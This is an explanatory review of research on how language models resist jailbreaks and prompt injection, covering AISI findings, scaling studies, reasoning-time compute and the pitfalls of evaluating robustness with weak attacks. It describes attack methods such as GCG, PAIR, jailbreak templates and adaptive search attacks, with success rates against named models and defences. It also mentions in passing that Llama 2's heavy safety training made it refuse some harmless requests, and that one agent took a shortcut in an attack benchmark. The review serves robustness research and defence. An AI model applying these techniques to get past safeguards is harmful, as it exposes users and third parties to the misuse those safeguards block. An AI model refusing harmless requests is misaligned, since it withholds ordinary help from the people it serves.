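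The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more than 30 AI systems. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they examined. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known technique to extract answers about biological misuse. A simple attack was not enough for another system released six months later, where the same task took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

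Progress against jailbreaks is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies describes a system that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improvement more to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

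FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 fit this pattern, since crude sampling worked against two leading closed models and failed against two others. The other two may still have had weaknesses that the test could not reveal. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after Anthropic addressed the problem. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

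In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left it out of its tests because of the cost of searching against a live target. Its results may not apply to the newer models released since July.

Simple attacks are much more likely to be enough against open-weight models, because users can leave out any safeguards outside the model. AISI reports that basic techniques can remove trained refusals with few resources, and the developer can't repair a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

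## What these attacks show about robustness and model size

Developers have made language models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the evidence is mixed on whether this also makes them harder to attack. Larger models are often harder to attack, though safety training seems to account for much of the difference, and extra computation helps attackers too.

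### Kinds of scaling

Studies of scaling ask how robustness changes as one of several quantities grows:

- model size, the number of weights (parameters) $N$
- training data, the number of tokens $D$ that the model reads in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training
- adversarial-training compute, which covers both the search for attacked examples and the training on them
- attack compute, the computation spent on attacking
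- answer-time compute, which a model spends on each reply, mostly by writing out its reasoning before it answers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses standard approximations to estimate compute. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations and a backward pass about $4NL$, so training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$. Training a model with a billion parameters on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

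Whether a larger model appears more robust can depend on the unit used to measure attack effort. Suppose that 100 steps of GCG are enough to break both a small model and one ten times larger. The two are equally robust if effort is measured in steps, but the larger one takes ten times as many operations to break. The effort is equal again as a share of each model's pretraining compute, provided that both models were trained on the same amount of text.

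### Image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size, data or training compute. Many are power laws, in which the error is proportional to $C^{-b}$ for compute $C$ and a constant $b$. If $b$ were 0.1, halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much compute.

Scale does help image classifiers. Howe and colleagues cite studies in which more unlabelled training images, deeper networks and wider networks each improved robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) both derived scaling laws for robustness and concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024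 paper, with which it shares an author, as evidence that scaling up existing forms of adversarial training is highly inefficient.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that scaled up both the network and the data for adversarial training. Its best classifier had about a billion parameters and was trained on about five billion examples. It classified 71% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, more than 10 percentage points above earlier work. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, so tiny changes to pixels still lowered its accuracy by about 13 points.

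### Pythia and Qwen2.5 under attack

Howe and colleagues looked for similar trends in two families of open-weight language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size varies while the amount of data stays fixed. Qwen2.5 is newer and much more capable, but its developer has not released the training data, and the larger models may have been trained on less text than the smallest one.

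For most of the experiments, they turned each model into a classifier by giving it a new output layer that chooses between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models between 0.5 and 14 billion. A wrong label is easy to recognise, whereas researchers often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Even tiny models can also do most of these tasks well:

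| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy of smallest Pythia | Accuracy of largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
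| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The attack success rate covered only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack. On Helpful and Harmless, the models' accuracy was barely above chance, so many of their correct answers were probably correct by only a narrow margin.

All three attacks added a suffix to the text. The simplest drew ten random tokens and kept drawing new ones until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. GCG optimised ten tokens separately for each example, with 128 candidates per step. BEAST used a suffix of 25 tokens.

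In the first experiment, GCG took ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and two on the other tasks. Howe and colleagues chose these step counts to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between models would disappear. Ten steps use 1,280 evaluations, compared with 256,000 in the original jailbreak runs, although flipping one of two labels is easier than a jailbreak.

### Size without safety training

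Larger models were much more robust on IMDB, where GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The trend was unreliable on Spam, where the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Results for Qwen2.5 were similar. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and size had no clear effect on Helpful. Differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training text, so the small models learned from them.

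The seventh task was the only one in which robustness improved steadily with model size. In this task, the attack tried to make the chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Howe and colleagues think the trend is due to safety training, which these models had received and the classifiers had not. Without an attack, the smallest model refused 55.6% of the questions, while the largest refused 98.1%.

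More attack compute raised the success rate smoothly in every family and for every attack. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attack compute, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. With $a = 0.5$, for example, four times the compute doubles the odds, which would raise a success rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%.

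The larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so attackers gained less from each increase in compute. But on PasswordMatch and WordLength, model size hardly affected how much GCG gained, and on Spam, BEAST gained more against larger Pythia models. GCG also needed more steps to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. A larger Qwen2.5 classifier therefore took more compute to attack mainly because each step required more computation.

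### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. Each round worked as follows:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the ordinary training data.
3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.

Sampling favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. The attack grew from 8 to 64 steps during training, because an attack with a fixed number of steps soon stopped finding errors. The smallest Pythia model received 60 rounds and the largest five, so that every size used a similar amount of compute.

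Five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held against 128 steps of GCG, twice as many as in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. The larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

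*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) later reanalysed the same data to compare the compute used for adversarial training with the compute used for pretraining. The analysis, whose method was fixed in advance, measured how much adversarial-training compute brought GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10%. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, this amount grew as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training, but ten times as much for pretraining. Adversarial training took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% as much for the largest.

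The estimates for the other three tasks in the analysis were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for WordLength was too uncertain to classify. Canale notes that all of them may be biased. The smaller models faced attacks that strengthened more slowly over more rounds, which probably inflated their costs and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

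### Attacks that differ from those in training

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models under conditions they had not been trained on. Training against GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack, and this protection carried over equally well at every model size.

Training against a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. Training against random tokens lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and it helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple lessons, such as distrusting an odd suffix, help small models more because they start out worse. In Canale's analysis, no model trained against random tokens brought GCG's success rate down to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

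The models had learned to resist adversarial tokens at the end of the text, and size helped them generalise to a small change in the tokens' position but not to a large one. When GCG inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while smaller ones improved slowly with training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, models of all sizes lacked reliable protection, although that test used only one training run per model because it took a lot of compute.

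### The balance between attack and defence

For each Pythia model, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needed to succeed on 2% of Spam examples, and plotted it against the compute used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, meaning that doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attack needed.

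Suppose the slope is 0.5, and that after 100 units of compute go into adversarial training, an attacker needs 10 units per example to succeed 2% of the time. If the defender quadruples training to 400 units, the attacker only has to double to 20 units to keep that success rate. If the attacker also quadruples its compute, the success rate rises above 2%, so the attacker gains when both sides scale up at the same rate.

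Larger models could still favour the defender, because attackers needed more compute to break them after the same amount of training. For example, if each of four models took three times as much compute to attack as the one before, 100 units of training on each might force the attacker to use 10, 30, 90 and 270 units. The slope for each model would still be 0.5, but attacking the fourth would take more compute than defending it.

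Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation, and the slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Even if attack and defence required equal compute, the two sides would not be in the same position. A developer does adversarial training once to protect every copy of the model, while an attacker must use compute again for each input but may need only one success.

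### Chat models of different sizes

Studies of jailbreaks add evidence from models that people actually talk to. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three chat models and found that it succeeded less often as size increased:

| Model | Harmful requests, judged by refusal phrases | Harmful requests, judged by GPT-4o | Harmful coding requests, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
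| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Checking responses for refusal phrases inflated the measured attack success rate about as much for Qwen2.5 as for Llama. This method failed completely for GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the listed phrases in that reasoning.

Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which makes it harder for GCG to find a low loss. But the three models come from different developers, who trained them in different ways, so the comparison can't separate size from training. On coding requests, the difference between the two smaller models was no larger than the variation between runs.

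Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, made a cleaner comparison with three chat models from the Qwen2.5 family. They recorded the compute needed to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of operations. The template attack wraps the request in a ready-made jailbreak, such as a role-play, chosen at random from eight:

| Model | GCG success in 10 steps | GCG compute for 50% success | Template success in 10 attempts | Template compute for 50% success |
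|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

GCG used twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest model was about 15 times the size, so each step also took far more compute. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack. The templates worked nearly equally well on models of every size. Their compute figures are hard to interpret because they include the compute used by a judge model to score each response, which doesn't depend on the size of the target.

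Training mattered more than size in these experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. GCG succeeded on every request before chat training, on 31% after the model learned to imitate good responses, and on more than 50% after two further stages. The templates' success rate fell from 100% to 50%, then rose to 90%.

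Safety training could make a model easier to attack with GCG. GCG's success rate was 67% on a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, compared with 36% on the standard version. The same training reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, from 98% to 75%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language but no optimised strings.

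### Computation at answer time

A developer can also use more computation on each reply. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, without adversarially training them for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

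More reasoning also helped against a white-box attack that optimised embeddings by gradient descent, although the attack succeeded nearly every time with enough unrestricted embeddings. Forty human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview at its lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at its highest. The averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16.

Reasoning helped much less against automated rewriting of harmful requests. The attacker soon found a version that worked, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a rewritten request may no longer be for anything the policy forbids. Attackers can also try to cut the reasoning short. A prompt designed to do this worked much better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

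*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Longer reasoning also made models better at protecting secrets in their prompts, but, as with o1, it made little difference to how they handled harmful requests.

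The result reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals it is at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20%. The harm depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked password is harmful wherever it appears, but an injected command that appears only in the reasoning may never lead to an action.

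Images are another weak point. McDonald and colleagues report that images made with gradient-based attacks to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. They propose that extra computation helps only if a model can still follow instructions when it reads the attacked input, an ability that depends on its training.

One experiment used PGD to attack three models that accept images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. The attack was meant to make the model repeat text shown in the image, and in some runs the prompt included an instruction to ignore that text. For the most robust model, this instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. It did not help the model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap for the robust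 model is large.

### Attackers that become more capable

The studies discussed so far vary the target but keep the attack method fixed. When a language model writes the attacks, the attacker can improve too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, then ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, and kept the best result for each pair. They measured capability by the score $s$ on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

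Better-scoring models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. The success rate depended on the gap

$$\delta = \log\frac{s_{\text{attacker}}}{1 - s_{\text{attacker}}} - \log\frac{s_{\text{target}}}{1 - s_{\text{target}}}$$

and the typical curve was

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. By this formula, it would succeed on 71% of requests to a target that scored 38%, 31% of requests to one that matched its own score, and 7% of requests to one that scored 82%. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that better open-weight models will threaten systems already in use.

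Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores implied, but later Llama models were not. Heavy safety training, which made Llama 2 refuse even some harmless requests, probably explains this. The formula also covers only attacks that language models write, so it does not predict how well GCG would work.

In AISI's competition data, by contrast, capability explained little of the variation in robustness. This may be partly because Panfilov and colleagues included very weak target models, which makes a trend with capability easier to see.

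### How far the results agree

These studies do not measure the same thing, even when they all report an attack success rate:

| Study | What grows | Measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Model size, attack compute, adversarial training | Labels flipped, or compute needed to flip 2% |
| Canale | Model size | Training compute needed to limit success to 10% |
| Tan and colleagues | Model size, across different families | Harmful answers after 200 steps of GCG |
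| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Model size, stage of training | Attack compute needed for 50% success |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Length of reasoning | Success at a fixed level of attacker effort |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Capability of attacker and target | Best success rate among four attack methods |

In the two most closely matched studies, Howe et al. and Ehghaghi et al. both ran GCG on chat versions of Qwen2.5 and found the larger ones harder to jailbreak. The Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had no safety training, did not become consistently more robust with size. This suggests that size helps mainly by making safety training more effective.

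Older results that Canale collects fit this reading. Among models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, human testers found larger ones harder to break if they had been trained with human feedback, but saw no trend in models without that training. HarmBench, a benchmark with many kinds of attack, found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't help in every comparison of safety-trained models.

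Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack. Many-shot jailbreaks fill a long prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, and larger models need fewer examples before they copy it. Zaremba and colleagues saw a related effect in some arithmetic tests, where the attack failed at the lowest reasoning levels because the model could not work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted. A weak model may therefore resist an attack only because it can't do what the attacker asks.

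## Whether a restricted set of attacks weakens conclusions about scaling

Each of the scaling studies described so far uses only a few kinds of attack, and often runs them briefly. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, gave GCG ten steps with 128 candidates each, about 0.5% of the evaluations in the original jailbreak runs. Such tests can prove that a model is vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence that one model is more robust than another, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial input exists.

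### Lower bounds on vulnerability

If an attack breaks a model on 30% of inputs, the model is vulnerable on at least 30% of them and possibly on all of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal, because a defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this, because if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

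Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. Let $R$ be the model's average loss under the worst permitted change to each input, and $\hat{R}$ its average loss under the attack actually used. No attack can do better than the worst case, so

$$O = R - \hat{R} \ge 0$$

They call $O$ the model's obscurity to that attack. A model can score well because its true risk is low or because its obscurity is high, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

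A study of scale compares two such scores. Since $\hat{R} = R - O$, the measured difference between a small and a large model is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{small}} - \hat{R}_{\text{large}} = (R_{\text{small}} - R_{\text{large}}) + (O_{\text{large}} - O_{\text{small}})$$

The last term disappears if the attack misses as much on the small model as on the large one. If it misses more on the large model, the large model looks more robust than it is.

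The same problem affects success rates. Suppose adversarial suffixes exist for 60% of inputs on both a small and a large model, and the attack succeeds on 90% of those inputs for the small model but only 30% for the large one. The measured success rates are 54% and 18%, although the models are equally vulnerable. An attack that succeeded on half of those inputs for each model would have a 30% success rate on both, which is too low but correctly shows no change with size.

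Uesato and colleagues showed that a stronger attack can change how defences rank. They attacked published image defences with a method that compares the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points, so it doesn't need the input gradient. In earlier evaluations on CIFAR-10, the PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy under attack and PGD training kept 47%. The new attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but made little difference to that of PGD training.

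### "Models of every size can be broken"

Using a weak attack does not undermine a finding that a model is vulnerable, because a better search or a larger budget can only add successes. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their scaling study, reports that 30 steps of GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time against classifiers without adversarial training.

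The conclusion also extends to attackers with more freedom. Carlini and Athalye's team argue that an image classifier that fails under a narrow limit on pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. But their argument applies only to the model, not to a product that also filters its prompts.

Attacks counted as successes also need to have actually worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that the language models used to judge jailbreaks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

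### "Larger models are harder to break"

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a small model and a 0.1% chance of breaking a large one, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

| Tries | Small model | Large model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
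| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Less than 0.1 |

A study with 100 tries would report a large benefit from size, while one with 10,000 would report none. Yet whatever the study's limit, the large model takes 1,000 tries to break on average, compared with 100 for the small one. The large model is therefore harder to break in the sense that it takes more tries, but this offers little protection if attackers can easily make 10,000 automated attempts.

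The example also assumes that every request to the large model can eventually succeed. If no prompt worked for some requests, the attack's success rate on the large model would level off below 100%, which would be a much more valuable kind of robustness. A test with 100 tries can't distinguish the two cases.

A larger budget only narrowed the gap in this example. A better search algorithm can remove it altogether, as an experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* demonstrates. Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow CIFAR-10 network and one with layers ten times as wide, using three training methods. These are the accuracies under attack:

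| Training | Attack | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary images | PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | FGSM | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| FGSM images | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD images | PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

A researcher who trained and tested with FGSM alone would conclude that widening the network almost halved its errors under attack. PGD reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, so width appeared to help only because FGSM is a weak attack. Under FGSM, these networks would also score far above the PGD-trained ones, the only networks here with substantial robustness.

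Width still helped the PGD-trained networks, but by 2.1 percentage points under PGD instead of 4.4 under FGSM. Weak attacks don't always produce a false trend, but a trend measured with a weak attack needs checking with a stronger one.

### "The trend has a given slope"

How much an attack's success rate changes with model size depends heavily on the attack, even within one family of models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG's success rate was 26 percentage points lower on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters than on the one with 0.5 billion. The difference was 5 points for ready-made templates and 2 points for PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded on 97% to 99% of requests at every size, so a test with fewer attempts might have shown a larger difference.

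The compute needed for 50% success rose by a factor of 2.5 for PAIR, compared with 20 for GCG. As with the templates, part of this difference comes from how compute is counted, because PAIR's total includes models whose sizes stay the same.

For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives an exact formula for the attack success rate, in percent:

$$\text{success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

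where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 points. The figure averages over random perturbations, geometric masks, added objects and standard collections of corrupted or stylised images. None of these searches for the worst change to a particular image.

Taken literally, the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters. This can't be a forecast of robustness to gradient attacks, because in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, PGD reduced even the wide network with ordinary training to 3.5% accuracy. The formula is better evidence about unoptimised disturbances.

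Other attacks can even reverse the trend with model size. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose. Among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it succeeded more often on larger models. Across all attacks, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

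*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar exceptions for multiple-choice questions. When an attack replaced words, smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones from the same family, and in several runs the largest model lost the most accuracy. An attack that altered characters had little effect on any of them. The researchers were looking for changes that would harm one model more than others, so their results show that these exceptions can occur but not how often they do.

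Testing a wider range of attacks wouldn't remove all the uncertainty about the slope, because differences between developers can easily hide or imitate an effect of size when a study covers only a few models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven language models, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion.

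Even within one model family, robustness depends partly on chance. When Howe and colleagues started from slightly different checkpoints near the end of pretraining, or used different random starting weights for the classifier's output layer, robustness varied at least as much as it did across a tenfold change in model size.

The study's results on transfer also changed between versions. In the first version, training against random tokens protected models above 100 million parameters well against GCG, but not smaller ones. In the later version, smaller models benefited more than larger ones. Both versions used the same model family and attacks but different training procedures, so even the direction of this trend depends on details of the experiment.

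### "Defence will eventually win"

This is the least secure of the four conclusions, because it extends a measured slope to models that nobody has tested. It also depends on an estimate of how much compute an attacker needs. A successful attack proves that the compute it used is enough, but another attack may need less.

In the earlier example, four models received 100 units of adversarial training each and took 10, 30, 90 and 270 units to attack. Suppose someone invents an attack that needs a tenth of the compute against all of them. The four models then take 1, 3, 9 and 27 units to attack, so each takes less compute to attack than to defend. The compute needed to attack still triples with each larger model, and the defender regains the advantage at the sixth model, which takes 243 units to attack.

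Now suppose the new attack needs 10, 30, 90 and 270 times less compute against the four models, respectively. Each model then takes one unit of compute to attack, so increasing model size never gives the defender the advantage. The existing experiments can't rule this out, because they only measure how much compute particular attacks need.

An attacker may also avoid searching on the large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on another model and used them against Qwen3 8B. The suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests, but by the study's measure of success per unit of compute, they were more than five times as efficient as running GCG directly on the smaller Qwen3 4B.

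Developers can improve their methods too. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG produces examples for adversarial training inefficiently, and that using attacks on a model's internal activations instead might shift the balance towards the defender. They also warn that resistance to today's best attacks doesn't guarantee safety against longer attacks on future models.

### How much standard attacks miss

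Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models in October 2025. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually from tests against fixed collections of prompts or generic attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The researchers used four kinds of attack, though not all on every defence. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a prompt, received the target's response and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions for each input and updated the attacker's weights according to the results. In the search attack, a language model varied the most promising earlier prompts. The fourth kind was attacks by people, more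 than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that try to keep an agent focused on the user's instructions. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against them. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. One filter, PIGuard, held up somewhat better than the others, but the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

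Human competitors, as a group, were the most reliable attackers. On a subset of the tasks, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors together succeeded on all of them. But hundreds of people had many more chances than one automated run, so these results don't compare the program with a single human attacker.

Nasr and colleagues judge current gradient attacks less reliable than the other three kinds, but they ran GCG on only one defence. Their experiments show that standard tests can greatly understate vulnerability, but because none varied model size, they don't show whether the error grows with scale.

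*Claudini*, in which Panfilov, Romov and colleagues compared agent-designed attacks with published ones at equal compute, allows a closer look at the search algorithm. These are the losses on random targets for GCG, for GCG after automatic tuning, and for one of the two agent-designed attacks with the lowest average loss (lower is better for the attacker):

| Target model | GCG | Tuned GCG | Agent-designed attack |
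|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 2.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.41 |

Tuning GCG lowered its loss on every model but left their order of difficulty unchanged. The agent-designed attack reversed much of that order, and Qwen2.5 went from the hardest model to attack to the easiest. This may be partly because the agents had used Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma 7B during development. But the order also reversed for the two models they had not used, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3 8B was the harder of the two for GCG and the easier for the new attack, though the second difference is small compared with the variation between targets.

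This result shows that the choice of optimiser alone can change which of two models looks harder to attack. It isn't evidence of a reversed scaling trend, because the two models come from different developers.

Most of GCG's loss on Qwen2.5 came from the search rather than the model. The suffix had 15 tokens and the target 10, so an attacker could in principle fit the target in the suffix along with an instruction to repeat it. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, exploited this by starting its search from the target. Its average loss on new targets was 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this shortcut from their main comparison because it wasn't a better algorithm, but it shows that suffixes with much lower loss existed.

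The new attacks also worked on a more realistic task, which was to make a model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best published attack succeeded 82% of the time after tuning, while the best agent-designed attacks succeeded 100% of the time. The agents had developed these attacks on unrelated models with random targets, so the improvement didn't depend on adapting to Meta-SecAlign.

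On the 8-billion-parameter version, the leading attacks from two agents succeeded 84% and 92% of the time with a tenth of the compute. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters, so the attacks could take roughly the same number of steps on both. For a similar number of steps, the larger model was no harder to break. The comparison covers only one pair of models and 50 instructions, but it gives reason not to assume that GCG's trend will hold for better attacks.

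### Reasons to restrict the attacks

Using a restricted set of attacks makes results comparable across models. If an expert spends a week attacking one model and a day attacking another, the results reflect the expert's time as well as the models. Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and followed each original paper's test where they could. They caution that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. A scaling study has to compare models of different sizes, so it has good reason to run the same algorithm on all of them.

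The compute GCG needs is also easy to calculate from the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of candidates, whereas nobody can calculate the effort behind a human insight this way. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their measure to the work factor in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. They argue that a defence is useful if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth, even if it can't stop them all.

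Nasr and colleagues take the stricter view that a defence isn't secure if any attack can break it, even one that takes a cluster of GPUs a day. A limited budget is reasonable for estimating how much compute an attack needs, but it can't show that a model is safe from a determined attacker.

Automation also let Howe and colleagues attack more combinations of model size, task and training round than human testers could have covered. The suffix attack rarely changes the correct answer, since a spam email is still spam with ten extra tokens at the end. A rewritten email might no longer be spam, and then the model would not be wrong to change its label.

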